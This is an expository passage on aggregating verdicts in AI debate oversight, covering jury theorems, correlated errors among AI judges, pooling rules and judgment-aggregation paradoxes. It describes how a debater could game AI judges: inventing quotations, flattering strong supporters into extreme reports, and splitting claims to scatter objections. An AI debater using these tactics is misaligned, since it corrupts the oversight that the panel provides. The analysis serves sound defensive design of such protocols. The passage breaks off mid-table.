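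*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three or six. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of a conviction even when their private information suggested innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. That prediction is fragile because, under unanimity, a single person who votes sincerely can block a conviction.

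Coughlan (2000), *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argued that the model leaves out mistrials and communication. In many real trials, a divided jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. A juror's vote then also matters when everyone else wants to acquit, so she can't assume that the others think the defendant is guilty whenever her vote matters. Before voting, jurors can also tell one another what they noticed. The 1997 working paper of the same name identifies conditions under which adding either mistrials or communication to the model makes sincere voting an equilibrium, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Communication depends on jurors' willingness to talk, though, and Feddersen said in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity doesn't seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

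The problem should be milder in a debate than in these models. Judges read the same transcript, so they learn less from one another's votes. On a contested question, a judge may learn only that another judge has different values, which is no reason to doubt her own. The incentives below are therefore a bigger concern for an operator who uses majority rule with two answers.

### Votes that train or pay

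In debate training, a judge's vote affects both the verdict and the debater's reward. Suppose a judge believes that the road charge is right but catches its defender inventing a quotation. Voting for the charge would reward the invention, but voting against it to punish the debater would make what she considers the wrong verdict more likely. A judge who supports the charge might also vote for its defender every time, however badly it argues, in the hope that later models will take her side.

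The operator can reduce the conflict by having someone outside the panel check factual claims and deduct reward for false ones. Judges can then vote on the answer alone. But this gives the checker considerable power, and a debater can still avoid the deduction by misleading without stating anything false. A judge can also still vote to promote her own side.

Bonuses for agreeing with the majority also encourage judges to vote insincerely, even when nobody exploits the bonuses to offer bribes. Suppose a judge on a panel of nine believes B is right but thinks each of the other eight has a 60% chance of voting for A. If the bonus is $10, she can expect $8.26 from voting for A and $4.06 from voting for B. If others reason the same way, the count reflects which answer the judges expected to be popular, and an early impression that A is ahead can become a large majority for A. The problem is worst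 for judges in the smaller camp, because they earn the least by voting sincerely.

### When judges share their mistakes

Judges who vote sincerely can still make the same mistakes, and one cause is that they all hear the same misleading speech. Suppose each judge usually has a 0.7 chance of being right, but in a quarter of debates a debater finds a trick that lowers every judge's chance to 0.3. Each judge is still right 60% of the time on average, and the correlation between two judges' errors is only 0.125. A panel of nine is right 70% of the time, compared with 73% if the judges' errors were independent. A panel of 101 is right 75% of the time instead of 98%, and no larger panel can do better, because nearly every large panel reaches the wrong verdict when the debater uses the trick.

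AI judges share errors much more than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, along with related tasks. Each sentence pair came with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. To measure how much independent information a panel contains, Kohli used the formula

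effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

| Dataset | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
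| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column is the more useful comparison, because the operator would need an answer key to know which judge was best. The prediction accounts for differences in question difficulty, but only using how much people disagreed, so questions that are hard for models but easy for people could explain part of the gap.

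Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers, and a panel with the best model from each of the seven developers was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Weighting judges by their past accuracy barely helped, and the best of the stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap.

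Votes from copies of one model can be highly correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model to judge each case several times, with some randomness in its replies. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on a deliberately tricky set of comparisons, and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing model families also fell short of what independent votes would achieve.

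Unanimity is weaker evidence when judges share errors. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if someone may have captured the court, a unanimous vote to convict can't show whether the court is honest. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge voted to convict. An operator needn't reverse unanimous verdicts, but should check them with a fresh panel. Nine judges whose chances of voting for A range from 0.90 down to 0.10, as in the table that introduced the road-charge panel, would all agree only about once in 2,900 debates.

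Kohli estimated that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This is probably too high, because it comes from drawing ten labels at random from each question's pool, which ignores errors that particular people repeat or share with others like them. Even so, people provide independence that adding more AI judges can't easily replace.

### The 2026 experiment with several judges

The best direct evidence on panels of people judging AI debates comes from Carro and colleagues, who analysed answers from 507 participants in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about an obscure technology, such as 3D-printed organs, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement and said how confident they were, both before and after reading the debate.

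Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate in three of the experiments and sorted them into 72 groups of three afterward, so nobody voted as part of a panel. The groups' majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). After the debate, confidence weighting gave two more correct verdicts out of 72 than majority voting, too few to show that it works better. A judge could also gain influence under confidence weighting by overstating her confidence.

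Most of the improvement came from the debate. Of the 324 participants in the three experiments, 58.6% were right after reading the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the 72 groups achieved. That is encouraging, but using three judges instead of one added only about four percentage points.

The judges' earlier beliefs mattered far more. Groups in which most judges had started with a true belief about the general topic were right 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% (up from 19.4%) for groups in which most had started with a false one. The debaters didn't know what the judges believed, so these figures can't show how well voting would work against a debater that tried to win over the one pivotal member of each group.

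Carro and colleagues also let some participants chat online in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI judges. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

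AI judges were much more inclined to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompts gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels where most judges started with a true belief abandoned correct answers during discussion.

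In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges seemed to give in more often when their beliefs were true than when they were false, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The judges in these mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions in their prompts, so either the mix of models or the descriptions could explain the result. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting without discussion in the mixed panels.

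*SLMJury* provides more evidence against discussion among AI judges. Groups of three small models judged answers to maths, science and general questions, then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. The discussion reduced accuracy in every configuration. The models could see the reference answer throughout, so they had little to learn from one another and could easily persuade one another to make mistakes.

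### Choosing how the panel votes

Secret ballots are the easiest choice, since they protect judges from social pressure and make votes harder to buy. However, nobody can then ask a particular judge to explain a strange vote. Publishing anonymous reasons would help, but a bribed judge could include an agreed phrase to prove how she voted, so it is safer for the operator to publish a summary of the reasons.

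Judges should also vote before they talk to one another, and that first vote should decide the verdict. Otherwise, all nine votes may reflect one confident judge's opinion. But a judge who has noticed a flaw then can't warn the others, which matters in cases like the five-judge example. To address this, the operator can let judges submit objections anonymously before the vote and add them to the public transcript, where both debaters can answer them. This shares the information without showing anyone which side is ahead. If the operator also wants a discussion, it can take a second vote afterwards and publish both counts.

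Paying judges a flat fee removes the reward for guessing what others will say, but it also pays people who don't read the transcript. Carro and colleagues asked participants about an uncontroversial point in the debate and excluded those who got it wrong. An operator can use the same check without knowing the answer to the main question, provided it excludes people before looking at their votes.

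Varied judges are the most expensive choice, and the hardest to verify. Nobody knows which judges are wrong on a contested question, so the operator has to measure how their errors correlate on similar questions with known answers. Kohli suggests caution when a panel has fewer than half as many effective votes as judges. On the main dataset, halving the average correlation would raise nine judges from 2.18 effective votes to 3.5. Adding more of the same models would help far less, because the first five judges already supplied 1.96 of the 2.18 votes. An operator who can afford nine AI judges would probably do better to keep five and spend the rest on people.

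## Combining probabilities when some reports are extreme

A vote shows which answer a judge prefers but not how sure she is. Suppose five of nine judges put the probability that the road charge is right at 0.51 and the other four put it at 0.05. The charge wins by 5 to 4, although the average probability is only 0.31. An operator who collects probabilities instead of votes can see this.

Judges first need to know what event they are assigning a probability to. On a contested question, the operator could ask each judge for the probability that she would still favour answer A after another month of thought. Combining the reports is hard when one judge reports 0.999 and nobody else is sure. She may have found a decisive flaw, or she may be exaggerating. If the judge is an AI, a debater may have learned how to make it report that number.

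### Five pools and one set of reports

Suppose five judges report probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.999 for answer A. The table combines them using five rules, called pools. A probability p has odds o = p/(1 − p), so 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1.

| Pool | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 0.58 |
| Median | The middle report, or the average of the two middle ones | 0.50 |
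| Trimmed mean | Drop the k lowest and k highest reports and average the other n − 2k (here k = 1) | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of odds | Pooled odds = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) | 0.79 |
| Extremised geometric mean | Raise those pooled odds to a power γ above 1 (here γ = 1.5) | 0.88 |

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. For these five reports the logarithms are −0.41, −0.20, 0, 0.20 and 6.91. Their average is 1.30, which corresponds to odds of 3.67 to 1 and a probability of 0.79.

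If the fifth judge had reported 0.60, all five pools would have given 0.50. Her report of 0.999 raises the linear pool by 8 points and the geometric mean by 29. If she reports 0.999999, the geometric mean rises to 0.94, while the linear pool stays at 0.58. A report of exactly 1 makes the geometric mean 1 whatever the other judges report, unless one of them reports exactly 0, which makes it undefined. An operator who uses the geometric mean should therefore cap the reports. With a cap at 0.95, the geometric mean in the example falls to 0.62.

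Extremising makes sense when judges know different things. Suppose each of five judges starts from even odds, finds a separate piece of evidence and reports 0.60. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply the odds and arrive at 0.88. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, notes that means, medians and trimmed means always stay between the lowest and highest reports, so they can't reach 0.88. But if all five judges saw the same evidence, 0.60 is right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the plain geometric mean is exact in that case.

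Debate judges read the same transcript, so there is little reason to extremise their reports. Forecasters can fit the exponent γ to past outcomes, but contested questions have no such outcomes to use. Raising the odds to a power never moves a probability across 0.5, so it can change how confident a verdict between two answers looks but not which answer wins.

### How many bad reports a pool can take

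The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of reports that someone must control to push the result as far as they like. With five reports of an unbounded quantity, such as a sum of money, one false report is enough to do this to the mean. It takes two for a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest reports, and three for the median.

Probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, so "as far as he likes" here means as close to 0 or 1 as he likes. The table gives the breakdown point under that definition and the results one judge could produce if the other four report 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The last column is for a panel of nine judges who would each honestly report 0.40. It shows how many of those reports an attacker must replace with 0.999 to raise the pooled probability above 0.5.

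| Pool | Results one judge of five can produce | Breakdown point, five judges | False reports needed, nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.38 to 0.58 | 5/5 | 2 |
| Median | 0.45 to 0.50 | 3/5 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 0.45 to 0.50 | 4/5 | 3 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised or not | Anything between 0 and 1 | 1/5 | 1 |

An attacker who wants a verdict only has to move the combined probability across 0.5, so the last column matters more than the breakdown point. By that measure, the median is the hardest to move and the geometric mean of odds is the easiest. The linear pool looks safest by breakdown point because an average can't reach 1 unless every report does.

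### Why a median rewards honest reports

Judges may also exaggerate when there is no attacker. Suppose the fifth judge believes 0.60 and wants the published figure to be as close to 0.60 as possible. Under the linear pool, her best report is 1, which brings the figure to 0.58. Under the geometric mean of odds, she can report 0.92 and get exactly 0.60. Under the median, she has no reason to exaggerate, because any report of 0.50 or more leaves the figure at 0.50 and a lower report can only move it further from 0.60.

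Her preferences are single-peaked, like those in the median voter theorem. Moulin (1980) showed in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* that, with such preferences, a rule must be a median if it treats judges alike, never rewards a false report and never picks a figure that everyone likes less than another. The rule takes the median of the judges' reports and a smaller number of fixed ballots.

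The operator can change how the median behaves by choosing the fixed ballots. With five judges, the operator could add ballots at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If three judges report 1 and two report 0, the plain median is 1, but the median of all nine numbers is 0.6, the share of judges who reported 1. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues proved in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) that this evenly spaced version is the only rule that gives such proportional results and never rewards misreporting.

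*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends the idea to judges who give a probability for each of several ordered outcomes. Judges might say how likely the road charge is to cut traffic by less than 5%, by less than 10%, and so on. If the operator takes the median at each threshold, no judge can bring any pooled figure closer to her true estimate by misreporting.

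Moulin's result is that a judge can't gain by misreporting the figure she wants, but that figure may not be the probability she believes. A judge who believes 0.40 but wants A to win wants the figure to be 1, so she will report 1. If the other judges report 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the median is then 0.55, instead of the 0.50 it would be if she reported her belief.

Using the median also loses much of what the operator hoped to gain from probabilities. With an odd number of judges, the median is above 0.5 exactly when most judges report more than 0.5, so a verdict based on it is the same as a majority vote. In the example that opened this section, the median is 0.51 and the charge still wins. The operator can at least publish the 0.51 so that readers can see how close the verdict was.

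### Paying for accuracy

When the answer will eventually be known, the operator can pay judges for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which a judge expects to do best by reporting what she believes. Under the quadratic score, for example, a judge who reports a probability x that A is right loses (1 − x)² if A is right and x² if A is wrong. A judge who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5 and 0.30 if she reports 1.

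This works for a question such as whether traffic will fall by 10% in the first year of the charge. But no outcome will ever settle whether the charge is right, so the operator can't calculate the payment for that question. Laraki and Varloot mention other cases where payment fails, such as events far in the future and decisions that could have catastrophic consequences.

The operator could score judges against the vote of a fresh panel, which would give a definite result. But like a bonus for agreeing with the majority, that would reward judges for predicting other people's opinions. Scoring judges on factual forecasts is safer and would show who tends to be overconfident, though it wouldn't show whether they are overconfident about how to weigh cleaner air against a cost to people who live far out.

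Scoring rules can also guide the choice of pool. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) shows that each scoring rule in a broad class has a matching pool, which gives the best guaranteed improvement over the experts' average score, whichever answer is right. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the linear pool matches the quadratic score. The geometric mean of odds matches the logarithmic score, whose penalty for confident mistakes has no upper limit. If a confidently wrong verdict would be especially harmful, an operator might therefore prefer the geometric mean, but the guarantee takes the reports as given and doesn't stop judges from exaggerating.

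### Which pools forecast best

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for events whose outcomes later become known, so researchers can compare how well different pools predicted them. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used data from more than 1,300 experts to develop a log-odds pool with one adjustable parameter. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites this as one of two studies in which extremising improved tournament scores.

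In comparisons of simpler pooling methods, the median does slightly better than the mean or about the same. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled thirty forecasts at a time and found that the median generally beat the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten AI forecasts per question and found error scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. All three were much better than a single forecast drawn at random.

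Trimming the highest and lowest forecasts can help even when nobody is cheating. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* explains that a linear pool becomes underconfident as forecasters disagree more, and that trimming improves its calibration.

An overly cautious report distorts a geometric mean less than a linear pool. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs an AI forecaster five times per question and records 0.5 when a run fails. If the other four runs give 0.95, one failure lowers the linear pool by about 9 points but the geometric mean by only about 4. A judge who reported 0.5 to make a near-unanimous panel look doubtful could therefore have more effect under the linear pool.

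Forecasters in a tournament try to be accurate and usually gain nothing by moving the pooled figure. They also have different information, and extremising helps most when they do. An operator with a contested question has neither advantage. The simple pooling methods differ little, which suggests that the operator would lose little accuracy by choosing the median or a trimmed mean.

### What theory can guarantee

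Researchers who study robust forecast aggregation look for the pooling rule that does best in the worst case, when nobody knows what information the reports are based on. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) measured a rule's performance by its regret, which is its expected squared error minus that of someone who has all the experts' information and knows how to interpret it.

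Without further assumptions, no pool can do better than ignoring the experts and always answering 0.5, which has a regret of 0.25. For example, suppose A is right if two hidden coins match, and each expert sees one coin. Both experts report 0.5. Together they know the answer, but no formula can recover it from their reports.

If one of two experts knows everything the other knows and more, the linear pool's regret is 0.0625. In the worst case, one expert knows nothing and reports 0.5 while the other knows the answer and reports 0 or 1, so the average is off by 0.25. The best possible rule has a regret of about 0.0225. Following the more extreme expert does worse than averaging, with a regret of at least 0.0714, because the better-informed expert is sometimes the less confident one.

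*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) allows for more experts but assumes, roughly, that each additional expert's information is worth less when one already has the others'. It rates each way of combining forecasts by the share of the possible improvement over the prior (the best estimate before anyone reports) that it guarantees. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% and averaging guarantees 33.6%. No method that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. If the aggregator knows the prior, moving the average away from the prior by a fixed factor guarantees 41.2%. On a contested question, though, the debaters would probably argue about the prior too.

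These results assume honest experts. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, allow for up to k adversaries who know the truth, see the other reports and can work together. Each expert reports only "high" or "low". If the adversaries' share is small enough, dropping the k lowest and k highest reports and averaging the rest minimises the worst-case absolute error. With nine judges, at most one adversary and five reports of "high", this leaves four "high" reports out of seven, or 0.57.

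The operator has to guess k, but a wrong guess increases the loss only roughly in proportion to the error. As the adversaries' share approaches half, in most cases no rule can extract anything useful from the reports, because adversaries can contradict every honest expert.

Guo and Kong also pooled 100 image classifiers, each about 85% accurate, and added adversaries that always opposed the majority. Simple averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew, while majority voting stayed close to the best rule. When there were few adversaries and they answered at random, averaging beat the robust rule, which was too cautious. Majority voting did well largely because most of the classifiers were right, and an operator can't assume that most judges will be right on a contested question.

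### The judge who saw the flaw

Discarding extreme reports also discards the report of the one judge who noticed that B's main argument rests on a forged document. Arieli and colleagues point out that an expert who reasons correctly and reports 0 or 1 is right, so the pool should adopt her forecast. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) extends this to experts who are almost certain. If at least one of n such experts gives an answer a probability of α or less, the answer's actual probability is at most nα. With five honest, well-calibrated judges, a report of 0.999 for A means that A is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The median in the example is 0.50, and even the extremised pool gives only 0.88.

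The best pool therefore depends on how often such a report is justified. Suppose A has a 99.5% chance when the report is justified and an even chance when it isn't. The linear pool's 0.58 is then about right if one in six of these reports is justified, and the geometric mean's 0.79 is right if nearly six in ten are. The median's 0.50 is right only if none are. On a contested question, the operator has no record from which to estimate that share.

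*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar problem, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and there is no way to know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is correct.

A pool that gives more weight to extreme reports is still vulnerable, because a liar can claim certainty too. Guo and Kong show that if one honest expert may know the answer while the rest know nothing, a single adversary can make every pool useless. The informed expert reports 1, the adversary reports 0, everyone else reports 0.5, and the reports look the same whether the 1 or the 0 is the lie.

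The operator has to look at the reasons behind the numbers. *AIA Forecaster* found that a supervising AI agent that investigated disagreements among the forecasts did substantially better than averaging them. On a debate panel, the anonymous objections suggested earlier could serve the same purpose. If the document is forged and the other four judges move to 0.90 after checking it, the median moves to 0.90. If they check it and don't move, the operator is probably right to keep the median and disregard the fifth judge. Objections help least when only a specialist can recognise the flaw, and they give every judge a way to prolong the debate.

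### Weighting votes by confidence

An operator could also keep votes but weight each by the judge's stated confidence. This barely improved the verdicts in Carro and colleagues' debates, and it leaves more room for manipulation. If honest judges report an average confidence of 65.8 out of 100, as participants in one of those experiments did, a judge who always claims 100 has about one and a half times the weight of an average honest judge. On a panel of nine, four judges who claim 100 would outweigh five who honestly report 65.8, by 400 to 329.

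The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds also give more weight to confident reports. Under the linear pool, a report's weight is its distance from 0.5, so a report of 1 has five times the weight of a report of 0.60. Under the geometric mean, a report of 0.999 has 17 times the weight of a report of 0.60, and the weight grows without limit as reports approach 0 or 1.

Robin Hanson, who worked on a US forecasting programme, wrote in *Wanted* that weights can correct well for predictable overconfidence. He also reported that it works better to ask people how much their opinion would change if they knew what others know than to ask for their confidence directly. But a judge can report honestly on test questions and exaggerate in the one debate she cares about, and she can just as easily claim that nothing would change her mind. A stronger defence is to give each judge a fixed total of confidence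 to divide among, say, ten debates, so that claiming certainty in one leaves less for the others. Judges who care about only one debate will still put much of their total into it.

### What the debater aims for

Suppose each of the nine judges from the first section reports their probability of voting for A, and debater A's reward is the pooled probability. The table shows how many percentage points A gains from an argument that multiplies one judge's odds by 1.5.

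| Judge's report | Linear pool | Median | Trimmed mean (k = 1) | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

Under the median, A has reason to target almost only the centre judge. Small changes in the other judges' reports do not affect the median, although A would also gain by moving a judge from below 0.50 to above it. Under the trimmed mean, A has reason to persuade any of the seven middle judges, but no reason to answer the most hostile judge unless it can move her report past that of the next most hostile.

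The geometric mean of odds looks the fairest in the table, but it gives a debater an incentive to make its strongest supporters even more confident. Raising a judge from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the result as much as raising the centre judge from 0.50 to 0.91, and flattery or a show of certainty may be enough to do it. With nine judges, the same change raises the linear pool by only 0.001.

As with votes, the operator can use one rule for the verdict and another for the reward. If judges can raise objections first, the median is the better choice for the verdict on most panels because it is the hardest to move with false reports. The linear pool is the better choice for the reward because it gives the debater some reason to persuade every judge and limits how much the debater can gain from any one judge.

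## Ruling on a claim that has been split into parts

When an answer is too large for anyone to check, some debate protocols split it into smaller claims and ask the judges about only one of them. This makes judging easier, but a panel can then approve every part of an answer that all its members would reject as a whole.

### Why protocols split a claim

The debate about counting primes was recursive. One debater kept splitting its claim into subclaims and the opponent kept picking one to dispute, until the judge could settle what was left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, in which one AI writes a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, then blames a single call to a library, and finally says that the documentation describes a different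 version of the library from the one in use. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

A debater could split the case for the road charge too. Suppose the judges agree that the charge is right only if three premises hold: it would cut traffic, cleaner air is worth the cost to people who live far out, and no cheaper measure would work as well. Under a premise-based procedure, the panel votes on each premise, and the charge is approved if all three pass. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the panel votes only on the charge itself.

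### The discursive dilemma

The two procedures can give opposite verdicts:

| | Cuts traffic | Worth the cost | No cheaper measure | Charge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every premise passes 2 to 1, so the premise-based procedure approves the charge. The conclusion-based procedure rejects it 3 to 0. Each judge's own answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another.

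The law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager began writing about this problem in 1986 and called it the doctrinal paradox. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. One finds a valid contract and a breach, one finds only a valid contract, and one finds only a breach. Two of the three judges accept each premise, but only one finds the defendant liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit later presented the paradox as a problem for groups in general, and it is now often called the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

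### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, considered groups that vote on at least two premises and on whether both hold. They asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of judges' views, provided each judge is consistent.
- **Anonymity:** the rule treats all judges alike.
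- **Systematicity:** the result on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also required the group's answers to be complete and consistent, meaning that the group always accepts either a proposition or its denial and never contradicts itself. They proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements.

The contract case shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many votes it gets. If two votes out of three are enough, the court accepts that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant isn't liable, which is a contradiction. If two votes aren't enough, one must be, because the court has to accept either "there was a contract", which has two votes, or its denial, which has one. But "the defendant is liable" also has one vote, so the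 court finds him liable for breaking a contract that it ruled didn't exist.

### What each way out gives up

The table applies the main alternatives to the three road-charge judges.

| Procedure | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Approves the charge | Systematicity, because votes on the conclusion don't count |
| Conclusion-based | Rejects the charge | Completeness, because the panel says nothing about the premises |
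| Distance-based | Rejects the charge | Systematicity, because votes on one question affect the result on another |
| Sequential | Depends on the order of the questions | Systematicity, for the same reason |
| One judge decides | Rejects the charge | Anonymity |

A distance-based procedure picks the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with the judges' own answers. Approving the charge and all three premises produces six disagreements, two with each judge. Adopting any one judge's answers produces four, so the panel rejects the charge. But there is a three-way tie over which premise to reject.

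A sequential procedure takes the questions one at a time and skips any that earlier answers have settled. If the panel votes on the premises first, it approves the charge. If it votes on the charge first, it rejects the charge and then accepts the first two premises. It must then reject the last premise, even though two of the three judges accept it.

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that the conclusion-based procedure's incomplete result may be enough in law but not for judgment aggregation in general. That result would also be enough to reward a debater, but it wouldn't show which of the debater's arguments had failed. The premise-based procedure gives reasons, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that an operator can set it up so that it always produces complete, consistent results.

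Another option is to drop universal domain. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting is consistent if the judges fit a pattern called unidimensional alignment. In this pattern, the judges can be lined up in a single order so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. An odd-sized panel then adopts all the median judge's answers, which are consistent. The three road-charge judges can't line up this way because each is the only one to reject some premise, so all three would have to stand at one of the two ends. An operator can check whether judges fit the pattern but can't make them fit it.

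### How a debater can use the split

*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that when all the premises of a claim are necessary, a claim that wins a vote as a whole also wins a vote on each premise. Voting on the premises separately can therefore help but not hurt the debater defending the claim, and how much it helps depends on how that debater splits the claim.

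Suppose the case for the charge has three premises, and each of nine judges rejects exactly one, with three judges rejecting each premise. Every premise passes 6 to 3, although no judge supports the charge. With only two premises, at least five of the nine objections would fall on one of them, and it would fail. Both debaters can therefore exploit how the claim is split without saying anything false. Debater A can spread the objections over enough premises that none attracts a majority, while debater B can combine "cuts traffic" and "worth the cost" into a single premise, which the same judges would reject 6 to 3.

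The judges may also disagree with the split. A judge who would support the charge for its revenue alone doesn't think it has to cut traffic. If the panel votes only on A's premises, it accepts A's view of what matters without discussing it. Judges should therefore be able to reject the split before voting on its parts.

The order of votes matters most under a sequential procedure. If the panel votes on the charge first and rejects it, whoever sets the order of the premises decides which one the panel must also reject. That choice could affect later debates if they can cite the panel's findings, because the panel might have ruled that the charge wouldn't cut traffic even though most of the judges thought it would.

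### Judges who misreport a premise

Judges can also exploit premise-based voting. Judge 1 opposes the charge because she thinks it won't cut traffic, but she accepts the other premises. If she also votes against "worth the cost", that premise fails 2 to 1 and the panel rejects the charge, as she wanted. Judges 2 and 3 could each do something similar. Debater B could recommend this in the transcript by telling anyone who rejects one premise to vote against all three.

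In *Strategy-proof Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) studied when a judge can gain by misreporting. They proved, in a result similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that when the propositions are sufficiently connected, a rule that always gives complete, consistent answers and never rewards misreporting must always follow the same judge. They also found that conclusion-based voting is less open to manipulation than premise-based voting, which is safe only if judges are "reason-oriented", meaning that they care about the panel's answers to the premises. If judges care only about the conclusion, the two procedures give the same verdict in equilibrium.

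On a contested question, many judges will care mainly about the conclusion. If they all vote strategically, premise-based voting will produce the same verdict as a direct vote on the conclusion, but the panel will publish reasons that its members don't believe. If only some vote strategically, they will gain influence at the expense of those who answer honestly.

### How often the two votes conflict

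If each judge decides each of three premises by an independent coin flip, the premises all pass but the charge loses a direct vote in 8% of panels of three and 12% of panels of nine.

A conflict is much more likely if most judges accept each premise. Suppose each of nine judges has a 70% chance of accepting any premise, independently of the others. Each judge then has only a 34% chance of accepting all three. The panel upholds the charge 73% of the time when it votes on the premises and 16% of the time when it votes on the whole, so the two procedures give different results in 57% of cases. With a very large panel, the results would almost always differ. *The Probability of Inconsistencies in Complex Collective Decisions* (List, 2005) proved that as a group grows, the chance of a conflict can approach either 0 or 1, depending on how likely each combination of views is.

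People's opinions on different premises are rarely independent. Those who like the road charge probably tend to believe both that it would cut traffic and that the alternatives are worse. If two camps disagree about every premise, the larger camp wins under both procedures. The dilemma is more likely when opponents reject a proposal for different reasons.

### Which vote is more accurate

Suppose each of nine judges has a 70% chance of being right about whether each premise is true, and all errors are independent. The table shows how often each procedure reaches the right verdict.

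| The truth | Vote on the premises | Vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises are true | 73% | 16% |
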